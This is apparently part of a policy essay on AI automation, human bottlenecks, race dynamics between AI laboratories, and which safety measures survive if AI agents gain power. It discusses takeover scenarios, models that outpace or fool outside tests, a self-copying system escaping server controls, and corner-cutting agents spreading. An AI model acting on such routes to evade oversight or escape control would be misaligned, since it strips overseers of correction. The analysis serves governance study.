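| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

Human attention hardly grew, and the company stopped making code changes wait for it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This suggests the lost reviews had been catching few serious errors, or that automated reviews caught those errors instead. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, since a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so other companies may change more slowly.

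*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a more uneven pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes made with AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Their rate was lower than other contributors' even before agents arrived, so AI explains only part of the difference. Most developers still get their code reviewed, and the decline comes largely from a few very productive ones.

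Automated review works best if the reviewer and the author make different mistakes. If an AI author makes 100 errors and an independent reviewer misses one in ten, ten errors remain. If a second independent reviewer also misses one in ten, one remains. But if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first, all ten remain, and the company is falsely reassured because two reviewers approved the work. Catalini and colleagues expect this false confidence to spread when firms use AI to check AI.

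Catalini and colleagues expect high pay in the meantime for people who can verify AI's work and take responsibility for it. But when these experts record their corrections, they also create the data that trains their replacements, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". An expert gains little by refusing to share what she knows if a colleague shares it instead. Experts could hold out for long only if their whole profession refused together, and even then customers could turn to a firm that had trained its AI elsewhere.

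### Bottlenecks that engineers can remove

Code review delayed the company's output, but it gave reviewers no lasting veto because managers could change the process when it became inconvenient. Most internal approvals, reports and meetings work the same way. People who perform these steps can slow AI down, but they have power only if the work stops when they refuse and nobody can replace them or change the procedure.

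Bottlenecks in science are harder to remove. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck. It argues that the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. If agents propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, many good ideas will have to wait.

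This bottleneck is easier to remove in some fields than in others. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, a program such as Lean can automatically check a proof written in a formal language. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says such checking has removed a critical bottleneck in these fields. Biologists can't check a drug that way, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover. AI can still shorten parts of the process, such as finding suitable patients for a trial.

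Because experiments are still slow, whoever decides which ones to run gains power. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this choice as a selection problem that AI systems also face, since they must weigh the resources each test requires against how much they would learn from it. If a laboratory lets an agent rank its experiments, slow experiments no longer keep the scientists in charge. The scientists may end up carrying out tests that none of them would have chosen.

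### Bottlenecks that rest on law

A bottleneck set by law can last much longer than one that engineers control, because a firm can redesign its own review process but not the law. If the law requires a licensed doctor to prescribe a drug, a hospital gains nothing from an AI that could prescribe it alone. Its local rivals face the same rule, so competition doesn't push any of them to break it.

Liability, by contrast, allows a firm to remove people but makes it pay for the consequences. In the arithmetic above, with AI steps 100 times faster, the firm with 2% human work finishes seven times as many projects as the firm with 20%. If the slower firm catches every failure but one in ten of the faster firm's projects fails, damages per failure must reach about eight times the profit on a successful project to make the slower firm more profitable. If one in a hundred fails, damages must reach about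 85 times that profit. Rarer failures therefore require much larger penalties, which a bankrupt firm can't pay in full.

Liability for agents' mistakes gives power to whoever has to pay for them, because they have a reason to limit how agents are used. That may be an insurer rather than the employee who checks the work. An insurer that refused to cover unsupervised agents could change the behaviour of thousands of firms. But it would be protecting its profits, and it could stop requiring supervision once it saw from its own figures that agents' mistakes cost less than people's.

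Radiology shows that people can keep their jobs for a long time after AI becomes good at the tasks involved. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. Narayanan doubts that radiologists have kept their jobs because they outperform AI at any particular skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The clinic's experience is good evidence that AI doesn't quickly replace people, but weaker evidence that they keep power, because a headcount doesn't show how often radiologists overrule the software.

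A legal requirement for human approval preserves human power only if the person can refuse without losing their job and has enough time to judge. Otherwise the person is just paid to sign, like a company director who signs whatever an agent proposes. Whether lawmakers insist on real judgement depends on who influences them, so licences that reserve work for humans can protect people's economic power only while people keep political power. Clients may also vote to abolish a licence if it denies them cheap advice. That would remove a human bottleneck, but it would still be an exercise of human power.

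### Work that people want humans to do

Some human work may survive because customers are partly paying for a person to do it, a bottleneck that better engineering can't fully remove. A robot that ran faster than any sprinter, for example, wouldn't win an Olympic medal. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport, running a kindergarten class and comforting an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night among the tasks likely to remain human for decades.

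How much income human services would bring depends on how readily people accept substitutes. Suppose people spend half their money on human services and half on machine-made goods, and then machine output grows 100-fold while the amount of human services stays the same. If machine-made goods are a poor substitute (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half), the share of spending that goes to human services rises to 99%. If they are a good substitute (σ of two), that share falls to 9%.

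Both patterns seem possible. The critic oliviahelens observes that television largely replaced bards, and estimates that people spend at least 20 times as much on film and television as on theatre. Many people who love live performance still watch a screen most evenings. Parents may be much less willing to let a machine replace a teacher, but their children will have grown up with AI tutors and may not share this reluctance.

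A preference for human work also protects jobs only if the people who hold it have money to spend. If most income goes to a few owners of computing power, people will be paid only for the services those owners enjoy. If AI agents came to control most spending and didn't care who did the work, the preference would protect very few jobs.

Even well-paid human work of this kind might give workers little political power. When nursery teachers strike today, parents have to stay at home, which costs the parents' employers money. If those employers no longer needed the parents, a strike would still upset children and their parents, but the data centres that paid most of the taxes would keep running.

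## What competition does to constraints on AI laboratories

Constraints on AI laboratories could fail long before any AI agent holds power, because the laboratories' leaders compete with one another. A laboratory that delays a model under a promise only it has made may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival that made no such promise. By contrast, a licensing law doesn't put a hospital at a disadvantage, because its rivals have to obey it too. Game theory helps explain when restraint can survive competition, and the events of 2025 and 2026 offer a first test.

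### Two models of a race

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice*, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. A team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

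Suppose two teams know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the follower's. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3, and its chance of success then equals that level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore prefers to overtake whenever *s* is above 0.3/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below 0.3/*e* to stay ahead.

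| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |

The race is safer when the leader is further ahead and when teams mind less if another team wins. The paper finds that additional teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. In the example, the follower knows how far behind it is, so it can work out exactly how much safety it has to sacrifice.

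Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask which behaviour spreads if teams imitate whoever does best. A team that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that costs it the prize. Suppose the prize is close and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If a careful team working alone would earn 1 per unit of time, the expected winnings are:

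| | Against a careful rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reckless team | 1.5 × (1 − *p*) | 0.75 × (1 − *p*) |

Two careful teams do better than two reckless ones if *p* is above 33%. But a team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless does better by being reckless unless *p* is above 78%. Between these limits, recklessness spreads even though both teams would do better if both were careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the general formulas for these limits as 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), and argues that regulators need to act only between them.

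That conclusion assumes that a reckless team is harmed by the disasters it causes. If an AI system harms only people outside the laboratory, the laboratory faces no risk, so it gains by racing no matter how dangerous its work is to everyone else. Regulation could then be useful well below the 33% limit.

### When restraint pays

Both models end when somebody wins, but real laboratories compete again with every generation of AI systems and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose two laboratories face the same choice as the two rival states, with payoffs a thousandth of the size. In each generation, they get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose also that once either has raced, both race in every later generation.

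A laboratory that races first gets 5 instead of 3 in that generation, a gain of 2. It then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later generation, a loss of 2 each time. If it gives each generation a weight *w* relative to the one before, those losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today. Restraint is at least as good as racing if this total is at least 2, so each laboratory must give the next generation at least half the weight it gives the current one.

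The required weight depends on the payoffs, and a law can change them:

| Situation | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Racing alone becomes more profitable | 9 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Penalty of 1 for racing | 4 | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Penalty of 2 for racing | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0% |

With a penalty of 2, even a laboratory that cares only about the present gains nothing by racing. The penalty has to cancel the profit from racing, but it doesn't have to ruin the company.

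Patient leaders can also fail this test if they think the next generation of models will decide the race. If a laboratory's leaders put the chance of that at 60%, they can give later rounds a weight of at most 40%, and restraint breaks down in the original example. Restraint is also harder to sustain with more competitors. If it requires five laboratories to pass the test, and each independently has a 90% chance of passing, all five pass only 59% of the time.

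Laboratories also need to know whether their rivals are following the safety practices they agreed to. This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because that finding concerns information about rivals' capabilities. A laboratory that knows a rival's capabilities can work out how much safety it must give up to win. An inspector could report on a laboratory's safety practices without revealing its capabilities, though in practice the two are hard to separate.

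### The cost of waiting alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests that a laboratory should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A laboratory that starts 120 days ahead of its closest rival and pauses for 75 days per generation would be 45 days ahead after the first pause and 30 days behind after the second, unless the rival has to pause too.

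Anthropic has taken smaller steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to research more capable successors. The table shows how pauses of different lengths would change a 120-day lead if the laboratory paused once every generation and its rival did not pause.

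| Pause per generation | Lead after one | Lead after two | Lead after three | First pause that loses the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 days | 92 days | 78 days | 9th |
| 42 days | 78 days | 36 days | −6 days | 3rd |
| 75 days | 45 days | −30 days | −105 days | 2nd |

These are upper limits on the time lost, because a laboratory can do other useful work during a pause. Some of that work, such as fixing security flaws, may save time later. Still, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

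The faster AI progresses, the more of its lead a laboratory loses during a pause of a given length. If the whole industry doubles its pace, a rival can close what used to be a 120-day gap in 60 days, so a leader that pauses for 75 days ends up 15 days behind. To stay ahead, the leader would have to shorten its pauses just when its models were changing fastest and most needed careful testing.

If a law makes every laboratory pause, the leader stays 120 days ahead. A US law would pause only the companies it covers, so Chinese laboratories could still catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed,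 he would restart development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

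The clause resembles the strategy in the example, where each laboratory holds back only as long as the other does. It could encourage restraint if rivals feared that OpenAI would loosen its own rules in response. But a developer that already releases dangerous systems may not care, and then the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. According to Semafor, it dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

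Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents pausing as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore loosened its commitment in anticipation of a race that would force it to choose between keeping its promise and falling behind.

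Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competitors. Its models had come close to some thresholds, it said, but tests couldn't establish whether they had crossed them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but the results of slower laboratory trials were ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time the trials finished. The company also thought that some of the strictest security measures would be impossible without government help. These difficulties are real, and competition makes the testing problem worse by shortening the time between models.

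The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does.

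Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, where Han's model predicts the most pressure to be reckless. Outside those two commitments, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. With a 120-day lead and 75-day pauses, the first commitment might last only one generation.

Dropping a promise can be better than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes this view on balance and supports the new public risk reports, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Rivals have little reason to match a promise that everyone expects a company to abandon. But invoking a firm promise to pause might have made governments take the danger more seriously.

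Anthropic's later six-week delay shows that it still sometimes slows down voluntarily. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic said it would postpone training further if needed. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, so the delay doesn't show what the company would do if it fell behind.

### A threshold in the middle of a race

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research. The company counts it as crossed if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities that is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, and twice as fast as in any long period before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. If capabilities normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold progress in a year, as much as in two normal years.

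Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether Anthropic had reached this pace. METR studied internal performance data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

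That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly two. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document. METR calculated from the document's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so in practice the company used its own judgement to decide whether the threshold counted as crossed.

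Outside reviewers could challenge that judgement but not overrule it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition on 8 July, a week before the date of the models METR assessed. It said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which had proved difficult to define.

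On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. An earlier version said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR had published its findings five days before the decision, but outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and US law penalises companies that mislead investors, so the admission is weak evidence about what a private company would disclose.

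Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop any training. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic plans measures such as ambitious security research, centralised records of important development work and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. These may make its research safer but let it continue at the same speed.

METR's work also illustrates the conflict between inspection and secrecy. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other developers. *Racing to the precipice* gives some support for such secrecy, but the redactions mean that the public must take METR's main conclusions on trust, and that rivals can't use the evidence to judge whether Anthropic is holding back.

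The finding matters for restraint because faster research could leave fewer rounds of competition in which rivals can reward it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. She estimates, very roughly, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. A simple extrapolation from that estimate leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment, and her extrapolation could easily fail. But laboratory leaders who believed it would have much less reason to care how rivals will treat them in three years.

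### Agreements between competitors

Laboratories could agree to slow down together so that none falls behind. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. But antitrust law makes such cooperation risky, because competitors that agree to restrict output can harm customers.

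On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

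The subscribers may lose, but their concern is reasonable. Four companies that agree to release models more slowly could use the time to run safety tests or to charge more for old models, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they were doing. A law that requires every company to run the same tests avoids much of this problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing with each other.

### State laws and federal opposition

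Three US states have passed such laws, but none limits how fast a laboratory may develop AI. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

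These laws have already affected what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI released a document explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). If a competitor releases something dangerous, OpenAI can rewrite its own safety policy but not the California law.

The penalties are small compared with what a company could gain by racing. The RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a developer at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A fine of that size would hardly change the payoffs in the example of two laboratories. Laws like this work mainly by informing customers, journalists and legislators, so their effect depends on how those people respond.

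Legislation is also slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in January 2026, points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and SB 53 passed only in September 2025. The article questions whether binding rules would take less than a year when light transparency requirements took nearly three. A laboratory releasing a new model every four months would go through about eight generations in the time it took to pass SB 53. Illinois passed an audit requirement in summer 2026, faster than the article's reasoning would suggest, but the audits don't start until two years later.

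The federal government has both opposed and encouraged constraints on AI laboratories. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). Earlier that month, he had said that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the US far enough ahead of China. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged the use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a laboratory with access much like an employee's.

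Congress could weaken the state laws through preemption, which prevents states from making their own rules on a subject. It considered this in 2025 without offering federal rules in exchange. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's position that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Preemption matters a lot to companies that spend money on both sides of election campaigns, because one federal law could relax the rules in every state at once. Without Congress, a company seeking that result would have to win in each state separately.

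### Control over chips

The US government has much more control over computer chips than over what happens inside a laboratory. Until the licensing rule of November 2026 restricted the practice, Chinese companies could use Nvidia's advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

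If Moonshot is right, chip controls cause a far longer delay than any waiting period a laboratory has accepted voluntarily. They could also give US laboratories time to pause. Suppose a US laboratory has a 120-day lead, and controls delay its foreign rival by another 180 days. The laboratory could then take four 75-day pauses before the rival caught up. Without the controls, it would lose its lead during the second pause.

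Nothing forces US laboratories to use the extra time this way. The government adopted the rule as part of its rivalry with China, and a company could use a larger lead to sell more products instead of testing them longer. *Racing to the precipice* gives some reason for optimism, since a leader with a bigger advantage can take more precautions and still win. But that advantage helps little if the next US company is only a few weeks behind, or if the controls increase enmity more than they increase the lead.

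Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls, including the AI Overwatch Act. Transformer reported in January that opposition from the Trump administration was a major obstacle to that bill. The government can evidently restrict the chips laboratories need, but parts of it disagree about how far to go.

### Restraint without compulsion

Moonshot itself is evidence that competitors do not always take every advantage. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

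Moonshot made a real sacrifice but probably lost few sales, because most customers don't buy a model to attack computer systems. It also had a stronger reason to remove dangerous abilities during training because it planned to publish the model's weights, after which it could no longer withdraw the model or monitor its users. The episode suggests that even a laboratory trying to catch up can adopt safety measures that cost it little revenue. However, the released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

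Staff can press for restraint too, since laboratories compete for researchers as well as customers. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories didn't threaten to stop work, and a laboratory could ignore the letter without losing anyone. But Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Employees have this influence as long as laboratories need them, and that need could shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

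US public opinion favours slower AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) found more negative than positive views in five surveys. These polls show what politicians could do without upsetting most voters, but not how many voters would choose a candidate over AI policy. People who think AI is moving too fast can still pay for the best chatbot, so public concern may do more to produce laws than to change what people buy.

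### Who gains from a mandatory slowdown

Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the development of the most advanced AI. A company that complied could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful companies can build it safely.

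David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry getting rules that serve it instead of the public (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). Anthropic does have an interest in some of these rules. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A mandatory pause would let it be careful without falling behind. Audits and evaluators also take a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's.

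Sacks's side also has interests. The administration wants US companies to stay ahead of China, and investors in smaller AI companies benefit if those companies face fewer rules. Neither side's motives show whether the proposals would work. A rule can benefit both the public and the company that suggests it, as when a careful airline supports safety standards that its cheaper rivals would have to meet.

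A better standard is whether a rule would constrain the company proposing it. Letting an embedded evaluator publish concerns about Anthropic would constrain Anthropic. An expensive form that only newcomers had to complete would mainly protect it. Amodei's plan looks better by this standard than Sacks described it, because it would let the government block risky training, including Anthropic's. The details could still favour the leading companies, particularly if their own experts helped to write the tests.

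Some critics think the plan is too weak. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation, but considers even the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law that held every laboratory to that standard would remove the competitive pressure to fall below it, but would not make any of them safe enough.

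### What laboratories can't do without

The chip rule most clearly depends on controlling something laboratories need. A company can't train a large model on chips it can't obtain, whatever its executives think of the rule, though it can look for smuggled chips or foreign substitutes. State laws depend on the state's authority over companies that do business there. They have survived federal opposition so far, but they have required much less.

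This makes it hard to tell whether some constraints last because they are legally enforced or because they burden companies little. Anthropic's old promise to pause could have made the company lose the lead, and no outside body could enforce it. SB 53 is enforceable but mostly requires documents and reports. The chip rule is enforceable and imposes a heavy burden, but much of that burden falls on Chinese companies, which have no vote in the United States and little influence over its government. No US authority has yet forced a leading US laboratory to give up months of its lead.

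The government could do so by requiring a licence for the largest training runs, or by making access to chips depend on outside tests. A laboratory could then refuse only by giving up something it needs, and either measure could bind its US rivals equally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, though a government would still need to enforce it.

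## Which safety measures depend on human power and which could outlast it

Laboratories obey rules mainly because governments control things they need, such as chips, electricity and permission to do business. If AI agents came to hold much of the world's economic and political power, governments could lose that control. This suggests an argument that constraints on laboratories are futile:

1. AI agents will eventually hold most economic and political power.
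2. Constraints on AI work only while humans have the power to enforce them.
3. Every constraint will therefore stop working.
4. A constraint that will stop working can't change how things turn out.
5. Constraints are therefore pointless today.

It is far from certain that AI agents will win power, and constraints could help prevent it. Even if they do win, constraints would still matter. Some keep working without enforcement, and some temporary ones have lasting effects, just as a child's upbringing still matters after the parents lose their authority.

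A temporary constraint can change which agents gain power. In the earlier example of corner-cutting agents, buyers' penalties cut those agents' share from 50% to 26% in ten generations. If the penalties then end and neither kind of agent has an advantage, corner-cutters stay at 26%. If corner-cutters instead spread 20% faster than the other agents after the penalties end, they regain the majority within six generations. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment can likewise erode once human control ends.

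Constraints can also change how fast agents gain power, or on what terms. In the earlier example, agents start with 1% of all wealth and overtake humans in year 37. A tax that held their share at 1% for ten years and then lapsed would delay this to year 47. People could use those ten years for alignment research, or to negotiate while they still have something to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that even a slow decline can matter for policy now, because near-term choices may determine whether the decline becomes inevitable.

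The futility argument does succeed against measures whose effects end when enforcement stops. For example, drivers slow down for a speed camera and speed up again once the council removes it.

### Eight measures compared

| Measure | Who enforces it | Leverage they need | What would remove the leverage | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Regulators, courts | Fines, human witnesses | Laboratories with hardly any human staff | Published knowledge |
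| Outside testing | Government or private testers | Access, skill, time | Models that outpace or fool the tests | Improvements to models already tested |
| Power to block training | Governments | Control of data centres and electricity | A state that can't function without the developer | A delay |
| Chip licences | Governments, chipmakers | Few factories, traceable chips | New factories, or AI that needs fewer chips | A delay |
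| Limits on self-copying | Developers, cloud companies | Control of servers and accounts | One escaped system that can pay its own way | Very little |
| Rules on AI ownership | Courts, banks | Power to void contracts and freeze accounts | Courts and banks that AI agents run | Human property, if agents respect it |
| Shaping AI systems' values | Developers | Control of training | Retraining, or competition that favours other values | Possibly the whole effect |
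| AI representatives for citizens | Citizens, lawmakers | Loyal models, computing power, legal standing | Biased suppliers, or institutions that ignore them | Possibly the whole effect |

### Measures that need an enforcer

Disclosure has a lasting effect because a company can't take back what it has published. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and to have at least one qualified outside evaluator publish a review. But regulators need the power to punish companies that stop reporting, and they rely on insiders to reveal what reports leave out. A laboratory with 100,000 AI agents and 50 human employees would have few people who could notice a cover-up.

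People with very different expectations of AI support disclosure. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) endorses transparency, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. They also agree that today's AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. But the *AI 2027* contributors expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

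Outside testing works only if testers can keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five laboratories each released a model every four months, and a team needed eight weeks to test each one, a single team could test only six of the 15 models a year. Testing them all would take three teams, or five if the laboratories doubled their pace.

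A government could block a training run by ordering the data centre to shut down and cutting off its electricity if the operator refused. Amodei's plan would let the US government block risky training, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which could change the plan's prospects. Even with such a law, a government would be very reluctant to cut off a company's electricity if it relied on that company's AI to collect taxes and run air defences.

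Chip licences depend on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for two rival countries to trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of the chips. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, the missing 1.5% could do as much within four years as all the chips can do today. The licensed chips would also become more productive, so the hidden ones would remain a small share of the total, but that might be enough to train a dangerous AI system.

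Ownership rules need courts that can void an AI agent's contracts and banks that can freeze its accounts. If AI agents came to run the courts and banks, the rules would last only as long as those agents applied them. Even if people's property were secure, they might still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

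### Measures that AI systems could carry on

An AI system with good values could keep behaving well after people lost the power to punish it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training such a system to shaping how judges decide. Legislators can't foresee every case, so judges extend earlier decisions, and turn to principles such as justice when those decisions allow several answers. Similarly, developers train models on written principles or example cases and hope the models will apply them sensibly to situations nobody described. Higher courts can overturn a judge's rulings and legislators can change the law, but nobody could correct AI systems that had already won power. Developers would therefore have to get the values right beforehand.

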